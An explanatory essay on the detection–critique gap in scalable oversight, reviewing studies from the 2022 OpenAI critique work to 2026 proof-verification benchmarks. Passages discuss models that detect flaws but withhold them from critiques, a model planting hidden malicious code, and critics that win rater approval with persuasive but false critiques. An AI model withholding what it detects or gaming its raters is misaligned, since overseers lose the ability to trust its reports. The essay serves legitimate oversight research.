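# What Success or Failure in Closing the Detection–Critique Gap Implies for Oversight

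## Detecting a flaw, explaining it, and measuring the gap between them

The detection–critique gap is the difference between how well a language model can tell that an answer contains a flaw and how well it can state that flaw in words a person can check. It matters for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI models on tasks they cannot reliably judge unaided. Developers train language models partly by having people rate or compare answers, then pushing the model toward the kind of answer that people rate highly. But raters will miss errors when they check a long program, or a summary of a text they have barely read, and the model can then learn to give answers that look right but contain the errors that raters overlook.

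One remedy is to give the overseer (the person or weaker model that judges the answer) a model-written critique that states what is wrong with the answer. The overseer then only has to check whether the flaw is really there, which for many tasks is much easier than finding it. But the critique doesn't help with flaws that the model detects and leaves out. Researchers have tried prompting, sampling, steering and training to make critiques include more of the flaws that models detect. What their success or failure shows depends first on how detection and critique are defined and measured.

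### A summary that left out Minecraft

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) introduced a way to measure the gap, and one of its examples shows all the parts. The passage is a short story about a quiet king who gives no orders and does the work himself, and it ends with thanks to "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The task is to summarize the story's setting. The answer describes a medieval kingdom, a good and active king, and a narrator who is a child, but omits that the kingdom is inside a video game.

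Detection is judging that an answer contains a flaw, without having to say what the flaw is. The paper calls this critiqueability, and others call it discrimination. The model reads the question and the answer and outputs yes or no, and the researchers compute a graded score by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A critique also says what the flaw is. The full critique of the Minecraft summary is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. A critique is valid if it names a flaw the answer really has, and anyone can confirm from the story's last line that this one does. An overseer who gets only a "yes" has no specific claim to check, so they can either trust the model or reread the whole story.

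Suppose the model outputs a confident "yes" and then writes that the summary could be more detailed. That critique is useless, but the model may still have been able to write the useful one. A different prompt might produce the sentence about the video game, or that sentence might appear among eight sampled critiques. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, whether by prompting, sampling, steering or light training.

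Saunders and colleagues trained one model on all of these tasks so that the detector and the critic would share the same weights. With separate models, a gap could mean only that the detector was the better model. They expected that any mistake the shared model could catch in one role would be available to it in the other. But the model still had more training data for detection than for critique. For summaries, the training set held about 31,000 detection examples and about 15,000 critiques, and the ratio was also two to one for the artificial tasks described below. This difference might account for part of a gap.

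### Putting three abilities on one scale

A detector outputs yes or no, a critic outputs sentences, and a generator outputs summaries, so no ordinary test score fits all three. Saunders and colleagues instead used detection and critique to choose between answers, then measured the quality of the chosen answers. They did this with best-of-N selection, which means drawing N answers to the same question and keeping the one that looks best to some judge.

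1. For the generator, G, the model writes one answer and nobody selects anything. The average quality of such answers is the baseline.
2. For the detector, D, the model writes N answers, and the researchers keep the one with the lowest detection score, which is the one the model rates least likely to be flawed.
3. For the critic, C, the model writes N answers and a critique of each. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer whose critique did it the least damage.

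The verdict on an answer depends on the person's check of the critique. The researchers forced the model to write a critique even of a perfect answer, so the existence of a critique doesn't show that the answer is flawed. If the person finds the critique valid and severe, the answer counts as poor. If the person finds it invalid, it counts as the mildest possible complaint, so a made-up objection doesn't cause a good answer to be rated as poor.

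With N = 2, the choice might be between two summaries of the king's story, only one of which mentions Minecraft. If the detector gives the incomplete summary the higher score for being flawed, D keeps the better summary. If the critic writes that the incomplete one should mention the video game and the person agrees, C keeps the better summary too. But if the critic only complains about length and the person rejects both critiques, C has to choose at random. Over many questions, cases like this last one create a gap between D and C.

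The win rate is the most comparable quality measure across models. People compare the kept answer with an ordinary answer from the same generator and pick the better one, with a tie counting as half a win. G scores 50% by construction. D and C can reach at most 1 − 1/(2N), which is 75% when N is 2.

The cap looks odd at first, since a perfect judge might seem to deserve 100%. It follows if the ordinary answer is itself one of the N candidates. With probability 1/N that ordinary answer is already the best of the lot, so a perfect judge keeps it, and comparing it with itself is a tie worth one half. The rest of the time the kept answer wins outright. Adding these up gives

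(1 − 1/N) × 1 + (1/N) × ½ = 1 − 1/(2N).

At N = 2, the range from guessing to perfect judgement is 25 points wide, so a five-point gap in win rate is a fifth of the possible gain. Labelers also marked some pairs of different answers as ties, which narrows the range further. If the comparison were against a fresh third answer, the cap would be two thirds, because the fresh answer would be the best of the three a third of the time.

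On tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong, the win rate equals (1 + A − G)/2, where A is the accuracy of the kept answers and G here is the accuracy of ordinary ones. If the generator is right half the time, a perfect judge choosing between two answers fails only when both are wrong, so A is 75% and the win rate is 62.5%. That ceiling is lower than the one for summaries, so gaps of the same size on arithmetic tasks and on summaries are not equivalent.

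This method is less direct than measuring how often the detector is correct, and the paper gives two reasons for using it. First, better models write answers with fewer flaws, so a detector's plain accuracy would depend on which model's answers it was reading and how well it matched that model's flaw rate. Second, a detector can score well across different questions by learning which questions are hard, even if it can't tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question. Choosing between answers to a single question removes that shortcut.

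Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper, described a more direct design in the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Experimenters plant a subtle bug in a piece of code and train the model to tell the original from the damaged version. The model's accuracy measures detection. They then ask it to critique the damaged version and count how often the critique mentions the planted bug. Because they know where the bug is, they don't need an independent source of truth about the code.

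Leike argues that the detector gives a good estimate of the information available to the model because training adjusts all the weights at once, and so can draw on information anywhere in the network. He offered a deliberately unrealistic calculation in which one neuron carries the signal. Finding that neuron would take a number of labelled examples close to the logarithm of the number of neurons, or about 30 for a billion neurons. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that the detector might learn what seems like a problem to people instead of what is one. Leike replied that people can verify why a planted flaw makes an answer worse, although he withdrew the phrase "ground truth" for the result. Filan's objection still applies where the flaws come from human labels, as they did for the summaries.

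### What the 2022 experiments found

Besides summaries, Saunders and colleagues used artificial tasks on which a program could check both answers and critiques. In the addition task, the model adds two six-digit numbers, and a critique names a wrong digit and gives the right one. In 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, the model must assign true or false to a set of variables so that every clause in a list holds, and a critique names a clause that fails. In RACE, the model answers reading-comprehension questions, and a critique names a question with a wrong answer and gives the correct answer.

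The gap was positive on topic-based summarization and 3-SAT, meaning the model detected more flaws than it explained. It was negative on addition and RACE, where the critic beat the detector, probably because the check on each critique gives the critic help that the detector doesn't get. The 3-SAT result deserves more weight than a toy puzzle usually would, because a program judged everything and labelers' mistakes therefore cannot explain the gap. The 3-SAT gap also cannot come from the cue the authors suspected in the summaries, where a detector might recognize a careless labeler's writing style.

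The paper also compares five models of different capability. On summarization, the gap stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. It may have shrunk with scale on most of the artificial tasks, but it grew on RACE. Critiques did improve. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, and labelers who saw model critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. But detection improved as well, so the gap did not close.

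Giving the critic a single attempt may have understated its ability, so two further tests gave it eight. In the first, the model ranked its own eight critiques and showed the person only the top one, which worked better than a single unselected critique. In the second, the person read all eight and judged the answer by its most serious valid flaw. This worked better still but seemed to fall short of the detector. A third test, without people, asked the model to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones. Its score for its own best critique improved with more samples, then appeared to level off below its plain detection score.

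More sampling recovered some of the missing explanations, but the rest did not appear within eight tries. Better training might have produced them. The critics learned only by imitating human critiques, without the reinforcement learning that later became routine, and the paper lists this as a limitation. The labelers also agreed with one another on only about 75% of comparisons between answers. The flat trend was measured on a handful of models from 2022, and nobody should project it onto current ones.

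OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a summary for general readers, concluded that the models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". Information that a model has and can use but does not report is called latent knowledge, and a positive gap looks like evidence of it. The quotation leaves open whether the models are unable to articulate these problems or are able to but don't, and an overseer would need to respond differently in each case.

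In his AXRP interview, Leike called a large gap "very worrying", since it would mean that the people in charge miss many problems, and a small gap "somewhat reassuring". He gave the example of a model that plants hidden malicious code. A second copy of the same model should be able to recognize the code, and a small gap gives some confidence that the copy would mention it in a critique.

### Right verdict, wrong reason: proofs in 2026

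A newer way to measure the gap is to grade each response twice, first on its verdict and then on its reason. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) does this for university-level mathematical proofs. Its benchmark suite includes VerifierBench, a set of 888 proofs written by language models. Experts read each proof in full, judged whether it was valid and recorded where it went wrong. They separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix. Reading the whole proof matters because the first error is often not the fatal one.

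One of the proofs is meant to show that, among closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. It shows that any curve meeting a necessary condition for being the shortest must be a circle, and in step 9 it concludes that the circle is the shortest. This is the fatal error, because the proof never establishes that a shortest curve exists. Step 5 also contains a harmless mistake about the direction of a normal vector. A model that rejects the proof because of step 5 reaches the right verdict without identifying why the proof fails.

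The benchmark's first set of scores, called Rough, counts only the verdict. The second, called Meta-Verification, also counts whether the model located the errors and explained them as the experts did. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, does this grading with the experts' notes in front of it, and agreed with human experts in 96.7% of cases. Each set has three figures:

- The true-positive rate is accuracy on valid proofs.
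- The true-negative rate is accuracy on invalid proofs, so this is the one that concerns catching flaws.
- Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR), which stays low if either is low. A model that accepts every proof gets a true-positive rate of 100 and a balanced F1 of zero.

In Kong and colleagues' results, scoring the reason as well as the verdict lowered the true-negative rate by an average of 12.3 points and balanced F1 by 9.0 across eleven models. The highest balanced F1 with reasons included was 65.1, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The true-positive rate barely changed, as expected, because a valid proof has no error to explain. The size of the drops varied widely between models.

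| Model | True-negative rate, verdict only | With reason | Drop | Balanced F1, verdict only | With reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 55.8 | 14.8 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 73.3 | 55.1 | 18.2 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.5-high | 73.8 | 53.6 | 20.2 | 76.0 | 63.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 49.0 | 39.1 | 9.9 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 2.9 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

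Claude-Opus-4.8 has by far the smallest drop of these five models, but it also caught the fewest invalid proofs, so it had few rejections to explain badly. GPT-5.5-high caught almost twice as many and lost 20 points when the reasons counted. The gap therefore means little without the detection rate, because a model can have a small gap simply by detecting few or no flaws.

Because the grader gives partial credit, the drop is also not a count of wrong explanations. The grader awards 1 point for a full match with the experts, 0.75 for finding the fatal error but missing or adding smaller ones, 0.5 for a correct rejection on poor grounds, and 0 for the wrong verdict. The model that rejected the circle proof over step 5 would still get half credit. If every lost point came from 0.5 grades, the average drop of 12.3 points would mean the models gave poor grounds on nearly 25% of the invalid proofs.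 If every lost point came from 0.75 grades, the models would have found the fatal error every time they rejected a proof that had one. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the averages alone.

Other graders are stricter. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) sets rules for grading the rationales of models that pick the better of two answers. When an answer contains a planted error, a rationale gets credit only if it names that error. Saying that answer A is more accurate gets no credit, and neither does pointing to a different error. The complaint about step 5 would score zero under such a rule. The same model output can therefore produce a larger or smaller gap depending on the grader.

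A deeper difference from the 2022 experiments is that VerifierBench has no separate detector. The model writes an assessment and a list of errors, and the grader takes an empty list to mean "valid" and a list with a substantive error to mean "invalid". Every rejection therefore comes with a stated reason, so the benchmark cannot record cases where a model detects a flaw but has nothing to say about it. It instead records correct rejections with bad reasons, and some of those are surely luck. The 12.3 points show that verdicts overstate how much an overseer could learn from these models, but they are weak evidence that the models detected the real error and failed to express it.

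Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier and found that detection can improve with training. Their starting model caught 51.6% of the invalid proofs in a held-out set. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the verdict raised this to 67.3%. When the reward also depended on the quality of the reason, the rate rose to 72.1%, still scored on verdicts alone. The held-out set had only 94 proofs, so the gain from 67.3% to 72.1% rests on a handful of them. But if the effect is real, learning to explain errors makes a model better at detecting them, and a project that improves critiques could leave the gap as wide as before because detection would improve too.

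The pattern also appears outside mathematics, in language models that look for security vulnerabilities in software. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) treats correct verdicts accompanied by flawed reasoning as a systematic failure that binary accuracy does not reveal.

### A gap of 25 points

Take an invented case with round numbers. A model reads 100 answers, every one of them flawed. As a detector it flags 80. When it writes critiques, a careful judge finds that they name a real flaw in 55. Detection is at 80%, critique is at 55%, and the gap is 25 points. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the 55 all lie among the 80. Then there are 55 answers whose flaw the overseer can read about and check, 25 that the model flags without giving a usable reason, and 20 that it misses altogether. (A real experiment would need sound answers too, since a detector that flagged everything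 would score 100 here.)

The 25-point gap is compatible with four different explanations. It may be under-elicited, meaning that the model could write the missing critiques but the prompt, sampling or training failed to bring them out. It may be mismeasured, so that some or all of the 25 points come from how the researchers scored detection and critique. The flaws may be inarticulable, meaning that the model responds to something real that it cannot put into words a person could check. Or the critiques may be withheld, meaning that the model could state the flaws but does not.

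## What a gap closed by elicitation shows about the model's capability

Take the invented model that flags 80 of 100 flawed answers but names a real flaw in only 55. Researchers rewrite its prompt. It still flags 80, and now it names a real flaw in 78. The obvious conclusion is that the model could have stated the other 23 flaws all along, and the old prompt failed to bring the statements out. That conclusion rests on three premises:

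1. The new prompt gave the model little new information about flaws.
2. The number of valid critiques rose.
3. Detection held steady.

The argument is strong when the intervention is a reworded prompt that contains no hints about particular answers. It is weaker when the intervention is training, because training can add information to the model. Even when all the premises hold, the conclusion covers only flaws that the model already detected, so it doesn't apply to the 20 answers the model never flagged.

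Someone has to check the critiques to establish that valid ones increased, since a critic can also write more critiques by inventing flaws. Detection matters too, because the gap can close because detection gets worse. If detection falls from 80 to 55, the gap disappears, but the overseer has learned nothing. If detection rises, the new critiques may describe flaws that the model couldn't previously detect. This may have happened when Kong and colleagues rewarded their verifier for good reasons as well as correct verdicts.

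A steady total can also mislead, because the model might flag 80 answers both before and after elicitation, but not the same 80. Researchers can check whether the original model had already flagged the answers that the new critiques address. If it had for 20 of the 23 critiques, the conclusion holds for those 20.

### Eliciting and teaching

The premise about information is the hardest to test. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes eliciting a hidden ability from teaching, in which fine-tuning adds predictive structure that the model lacked. Accuracy doesn't separate the two, because a hidden ability and a missing one can give the same score before training, and in both cases the score can rise with more data.

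Their alternative is to measure how much information the model absorbs. The model predicts each training label before it trains on that label, and the researchers add up its losses. They then subtract the losses that the finished model would have on the same number of new examples:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, θᵢ₋₁ is the model just before it trains on example i, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on held-out data. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

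Suppose 1,000 labels mark answers as flawed or sound. The model starts by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and ends at 0.1 bits. If the loss drops to 0.1 after ten examples, the model has absorbed about 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. If the loss falls in a straight line over all 1,000, the model has absorbed about 450 bits. Both runs start and finish with the same loss, but nine bits is very little information for teaching a model what flaws look like.

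A small total still doesn't prove elicitation. Donoway and colleagues use a toy model to show how one example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data. They also show that learning the required format produces a short early effect unrelated to capability. Their definition covers supervised training on labels, so it doesn't carry over directly to critics trained by reinforcement learning. For those critics, researchers have to rely on rougher signs: how much data the training needed, whether the improvement transfers to kinds of flaw that the training left out, whether valid critiques already appeared among many samples, and whether uninformative training data works equally well.

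A critic trained only on programming bugs cannot have learned from them what a particular summary omits, so transfer to summaries suggests that training elicited an ability the model already had. Training may still have taught it a general habit, such as checking every claim in turn.

An uninformative control could train a critic on the same critiques, shuffled so that each is attached to the wrong answer. They would keep the format and tone of a critique but carry no information about that answer's flaw. If this critic improved as much as one trained on correctly matched critiques, its ability to name flaws would have to come from what it already knew. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because shuffled critiques might also train the critic to make things up.

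Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, trained critics on the same sampled critiques with two signals from the same judge model. One signal was which of two critiques the judge preferred. The other was how often the judge preferred the revised answer that a critique led to over the original. With critiques from the untrained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a separate grader (GPT-4) preferred the revisions 70.8% of the time on datasets that the training hadn't used. Training on preferences between critiques raised this to 72.3%, and training on preferences between revised and original answers raised it to 81.1%. So practice at writing critiques accounts for little of the gain, and the information in the signal mattered a lot. But the signal may only have shown the critic which of the critiques it could already write were useful.

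An experiment with poems shows the same ambiguity. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested an elicitation method that uses no human labels. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had to judge which of two poems was better, where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing. The model can surely recognize the word "sun", but it had no indication that this was the criterion. A critic could be in a similar position if it registers a defect but has no reason to think that the overseer would call it a flaw. A single sentence of instruction might then close much of the gap by adding information about what counts as a flaw, without revealing where the flaws are.

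### When valid critiques are present but rare

Suppose a model names a certain flaw in 5% of its critiques. A researcher who samples one critique will usually conclude that the model can't state the flaw. The chance that at least one of k independent samples names it is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ,

which is about 34% for 8 samples and 92% for 50. If training later raises the rate from 5% to 90%, the single-sample score improves enormously, although the model could already produce the critique. The calculation also shows why the eight samples that Saunders and colleagues drew could not rule out an ability of this kind. At a rate of 1% per sample, it would take about 255 samples to reach the same 92%.

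The rate has to hold for each flaw, though, not just on average. An average of 5% could mean that the model identifies each flaw in 5% of samples, or that it identifies the same one flaw in twenty in every sample and never identifies the rest. In the second case, taking 50 samples reveals no more flaws than taking one.

A bigger problem is that a critic can find a flaw by luck. If one line of a twenty-line program has a bug, a critic that picks a line at random will be right about the location 5% of the time. Fifty such critiques will probably include the right line, even though the model has shown no ability to find bugs. A valid critique among many samples is evidence of ability only if it appears more often than guessing would produce it, or if its explanation is too specific to be a guess. One check is to sample critiques of a corrected version of the answer. If the same complaint appears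 just as often when the flaw is gone, the model wasn't responding to the flaw.

Research on mathematical reasoning uses the same test under the name pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that base models, which have not yet had this kind of reinforcement learning, already produce correct outputs within 128 or 1,024 attempts. The paper acknowledges that even random text would contain the answer given an astronomical number of attempts, but 128 and 1,024 are far smaller numbers. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) gives stronger evidence. A better way of sampling from the base model, with no additional training, nearly matched the single-attempt results of reinforcement learning on the kinds of task that the learning had targeted, so the extra ability cannot have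 come from new training data.

Other results point the other way:

- In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter base model never caught up with its trained version on AIME, a mathematics competition, however many samples the researchers drew. The paper also attributes some of the convergence seen elsewhere to training, which makes a model's outputs less varied, so that extra samples help it less.
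- In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), on one category of agent tasks, the base model was slightly ahead with one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%) and the trained model was four points ahead with 64. The paper concludes that the trained model solves problems the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. A four-point lead at 64 doesn't establish that.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning added real capability only when pre-training had included little of the task and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. On tasks that pre-training had covered well, the base model caught up with the RL-trained model as the number of samples increased. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October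 2026) still describes the question of whether RL adds capability as debated, while noting that base models already verify and backtrack.

If critiques follow the same pattern, training on common flaws such as arithmetic slips would mostly elicit an ability the model already has, while training on unusual flaws could teach a new one. This is an extrapolation, because these experiments scored solutions, not critiques. In either case, the difference between 5% and 90% valid critiques matters to an overseer. At 5%, someone has to find the one valid critique among twenty, and an overseer who could do that reliably would hardly need the critic.

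### Errors that models fix without mentioning

Some models seem to notice an error and fix it without mentioning it, which would make them good candidates for elicitation. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. The researchers inserted an arithmetic error at the start of the reasoning and let the model continue. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs, she eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted step claims that 3 + 4 = 6. The model's reasoning continues from this error and concludes that Janet makes $20, but its final answer adds three and four correctly and gives $18.

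On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, three R1 models (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) reached the correct final answer without correcting the error in 55% to 78% of cases. They explicitly corrected it in under 6%. On the harder MATH500 set, they recovered silently in 41% to 59% of cases. Qwen3-4B, from a different model family, explicitly corrected the error in 42.7% of the GSM8K cases. Phan and colleagues call the silent recovery a hidden critique ability. They ruled out memorized answers by rewriting the problems with new names and numbers, and the R1 models still recovered in about 70% of cases.

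But a model can reach $18 without detecting the error. When it writes the final answer, it may add three and four again and get the right sum without comparing it with the earlier one. In that case, there would be no suppressed critique to elicit. The researchers tried to rule this out by hiding the original question, so that the model saw only the faulty reasoning. Recovery on GSM8K fell to between 41% and 67% for the R1 models, which is still high. In the published example, though, the faulty reasoning still contains every number needed to redo the problem.

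The results of two other variants fit recomputation at least as well. When the researchers cut the reasoning off right after the false sum, the R1 models recovered in 67% to 80% of GSM8K cases, more than in the standard setup. When they made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above", recovery fell from 55% to 32% for the smallest R1 model and from 74% to 63% for the largest. Some recoveries therefore seem to depend on the model disregarding its earlier reasoning.

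Recovery from the models' own errors was also rare. Without inserted errors, at most 1.9% of all answers were correct despite wrong reasoning. This figure isn't directly comparable with 55% to 78%, because most of the reasoning was correct and needed no recovery. When their reasoning on GSM8K was wrong, the four models recovered in roughly 5% to 11% of cases. That is still far lower, perhaps because 3 + 4 = 6 is a mistake these models would almost never make themselves. If a model makes an error because it lacks the knowledge to avoid it, redoing the step will tend to repeat the error.

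The steering experiment is more useful as evidence of elicitation. Phan and colleagues averaged the model's internal activations over final answers that followed silent recoveries, then subtracted the average over ordinary correct runs to get what they call the critique vector. When they translated the vector into the model's vocabulary, the closest words included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Wait". They then added it to the model's activations while the model looked for the faulty step in someone else's solution.

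On ProcessBench, a set of human-annotated math solutions, adding the vector raised accuracy on flawed solutions by about 5 points for all four models. Overall accuracy, which includes sound solutions, rose by about 2 points. Subtracting the vector made the models worse, and steering with the embedding of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect.

The same vector is used for every solution, so it can't contain the location of any particular error. The models must have computed the location from the solution itself, which means they had some error-finding ability that they weren't using. That satisfies the premise about new information better than any training method can. However, the improvement was in giving the number of the faulty step, which is closer to detection than to critique. Nobody measured whether the models' written explanations caught up. The vector may also just make a model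 more likely to recheck its work, in which case it would help only where rechecking gives the right result. Phan and colleagues suggest something similar for AIME problems, where the gains were modest. They think errors there come more from missing knowledge than from failed self-checks.

### Training detection and helpfulness separately

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained critics with separate rewards for detection and for useful feedback, and reported results for each. An actor model answers a mathematics problem, a critic model judges whether the answer is correct and writes feedback, and the actor then revises its answer.

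The researchers first rewarded the critic only through the actor's revisions. With some versions of this reward, the critic became too cautious and left wrong answers alone. With another it became too aggressive and talked the actor out of right ones. In each case it got better at judging either correct or incorrect answers and worse at judging the other kind. They then split the training into two stages:

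1. The critic gets a reward of 1 when its verdict on the original answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.
2. The critic gets a reward of 1 when the actor's revised answer is correct, plus 0.2 when its own verdict is correct. A penalty keeps it close to the model that came out of the first stage.

The table compares these critics with critics that only imitated example critiques. Detection is the percentage of correct verdicts. Accuracy gain is how many percentage points the actor's accuracy rises from its first answer to its revision.

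| Model size and test set | Detection, imitation | Detection, Critique-RL | Accuracy gain, imitation | Accuracy gain, Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, MATH | 66.5 | 82.8 | 7.3 | 11.7 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 76.3 | 87.4 | 3.1 | 9.9 |
| 3B, AQuA | 62.0 | 69.9 | −3.5 | 6.7 |
| 7B, MATH | 67.6 | 85.2 | 6.1 | 12.7 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 79.4 | 90.4 | 3.1 | 12.1 |
| 7B, AQuA | 68.7 | 78.1 | −3.9 | 2.4 |

Detection rose by 8 to 18 points, so these results cannot support the argument that the critics began to express what they already detected. The accuracy gains also partly reflect better verdicts, because a critic that recognizes correct answers keeps the actor from changing them to wrong ones. To isolate the feedback, Xi and colleagues also tested the critics with an outside checker that identified the wrong answers. Their critics still led to better revisions than the alternatives, so the feedback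 itself had improved.

One of their ablations comes closer to holding detection steady. They ran the second stage without either the reward for correct verdicts or the penalty. On MATH, the 3B critic's detection fell from 78.7% to 77.7%, while the actor's final accuracy rose from 45.9% to 47.3%. We would expect this pattern from elicitation, but the effect is small and did not appear on AQuA, where both figures fell. Even on MATH, a correct revision doesn't prove that the critique named a real flaw, since the actor may have needed only a prompt to try again.

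The other signs are mixed. The 6,000 example critiques did not come from a stronger model, which counts toward elicitation, but the rewards used the true answer to every training problem. The critics also helped on two test sets left out of training, SVAMP and the much harder TheoremQA. On SVAMP, the 7B critic's advantage over imitation fell from 6.7 points with a single attempt to 1.3 points when any of ten attempts could count. We would expect this drop if training mostly made good critiques more frequent, although scores near 96% left little room for improvement. On TheoremQA, the advantage was about one point in both cases.

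### CriticGPT and a thirtyfold difference in compute

An earlier OpenAI project, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), found a much larger effect. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They then compared critiques of the altered code and rated them on several attributes, including whether each critique identified the inserted bug. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then trained the critic to score well on it.

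CriticGPT caught far more inserted bugs than contractors who spent a median of about fifty minutes reviewing each code example. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers extrapolated from tests of prompted ChatGPT models of several sizes and estimated that a model without CriticGPT's special training would need around 30 times more pre-training compute to catch as many inserted bugs.

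This thirtyfold figure doesn't prove that fine-tuning only elicited an ability the model already had. The critic's fine-tuning did use less compute than ChatGPT's, and a few months of ratings can't teach everything that a thirtyfold increase in pre-training would. But pre-training spreads its compute over everything in the data, while CriticGPT practised one task. A week of preparation for an exam can raise a student's score as much as another year of school, without the week covering a year of schooling or the student having known the material all along. McAleese and colleagues also call the extrapolation naive, and it applies to inserted bugs, the kind that made up most of the training data.

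Their data collection gives a better reason to suspect elicitation. They asked contractors to insert bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three samples. A bug could qualify even if the critic caught it in the other two, so much of the training may have made occasional catches more reliable. The improvement also transferred beyond code. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not coding tasks. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques marked down only 6% of such answers. The comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem. Still, CriticGPT can hardly have learned what was wrong with the non-coding answers from bugs in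 Python code.

There is also evidence that the training taught the critic something. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, so the content of the data mattered. The researchers suspect that raters agreed less when they had no known bug to refer to, which made the reward model worse. The critic also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Before the researchers added a search over many candidate critiques, it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on natural bugs. If the model could still detect the errors it had stopped mentioning, the training widened the gap for those errors while closing it for others.

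McAleese and colleagues didn't establish whether detection held steady, partly because the separate detector they trained was a poor indicator of what the critic could find. The model probably learned how programs fail in pre-training, and then learned from the ratings which failures people wanted to hear about and how confident to be before reporting one. One could test this more directly than the compute estimate does by sampling the model from before critique training many times on each inserted bug and comparing its success rate with the rate expected from guessing.

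## When critiques improve in appearance but not in correctness

A critic trained on ratings, as CriticGPT was, learns to write critiques that raters accept. If raters sometimes accept false critiques, the measured detection–critique gap can shrink without the overseer learning of any additional real flaws.

The invented model from earlier flags 80 of 100 flawed answers and names a real flaw in 55. In this example, there are also 100 sound answers, and the model's critic wrongly attacks 10 of them. The researchers train the critic further and measure the gap as detection minus the number of critiques a rater accepts. The table shows four possible results.

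| | Before | Persuasive but false | Objects to everything | Worse detection | Real closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers the detector flags | 80 | 80 | 80 | 55 | 80 |
| Flawed answers whose critique the rater accepts | 55 | 78 | 78 | 55 | 78 |
| Measured gap | 25 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Flawed answers whose critique names a real flaw | 55 | 55 | 78 | 55 | 78 |
| Sound answers the critic attacks | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

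A persuasive critic convinces the rater with 23 more critiques, but those critiques describe flaws that the answers don't have. A critic that objects to everything writes, say, ten complaints about every answer, and 23 more of its lists include the real flaw by chance. The overseer then has to check 2,000 complaints, nearly all of them false. If detection gets worse, the overseer learns nothing new, as in the previous section.

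The measured gap is two points whether the critic has really closed it, has only become more persuasive, or objects to everything, so the gap alone can't distinguish these cases. Carefully checking whether critiques are valid exposes the persuasive critic, but the critic that objects to everything can be identified only by testing it on sound answers. Researchers therefore need to report detection, valid critiques and false critiques of sound answers, because leaving out any one of these hides a different failure.

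Real critics both miss flaws and object to correct work. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested proof checkers on ten invalid and eleven valid proofs. The baseline checkers missed the flawed statements in the invalid proofs and raised pedantic objections to the valid ones. A stricter checker found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs but accepted only eight of the valid ones. One of the three valid proofs it rejected was arguably a fair rejection, because the checker applied the literal definition of a term where the human expert had assumed a convention. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they fabricated objections to right ones in every model pairing it tested.

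Counting how often a critic objects is an easy but weak check. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports that its critic marked 23% of reasoning steps as incorrect, when an estimated 19.1% were. This shows that the critic doesn't object to every step or to none, but it could still be objecting to the wrong ones.

### Plausible explanations make judges more lenient

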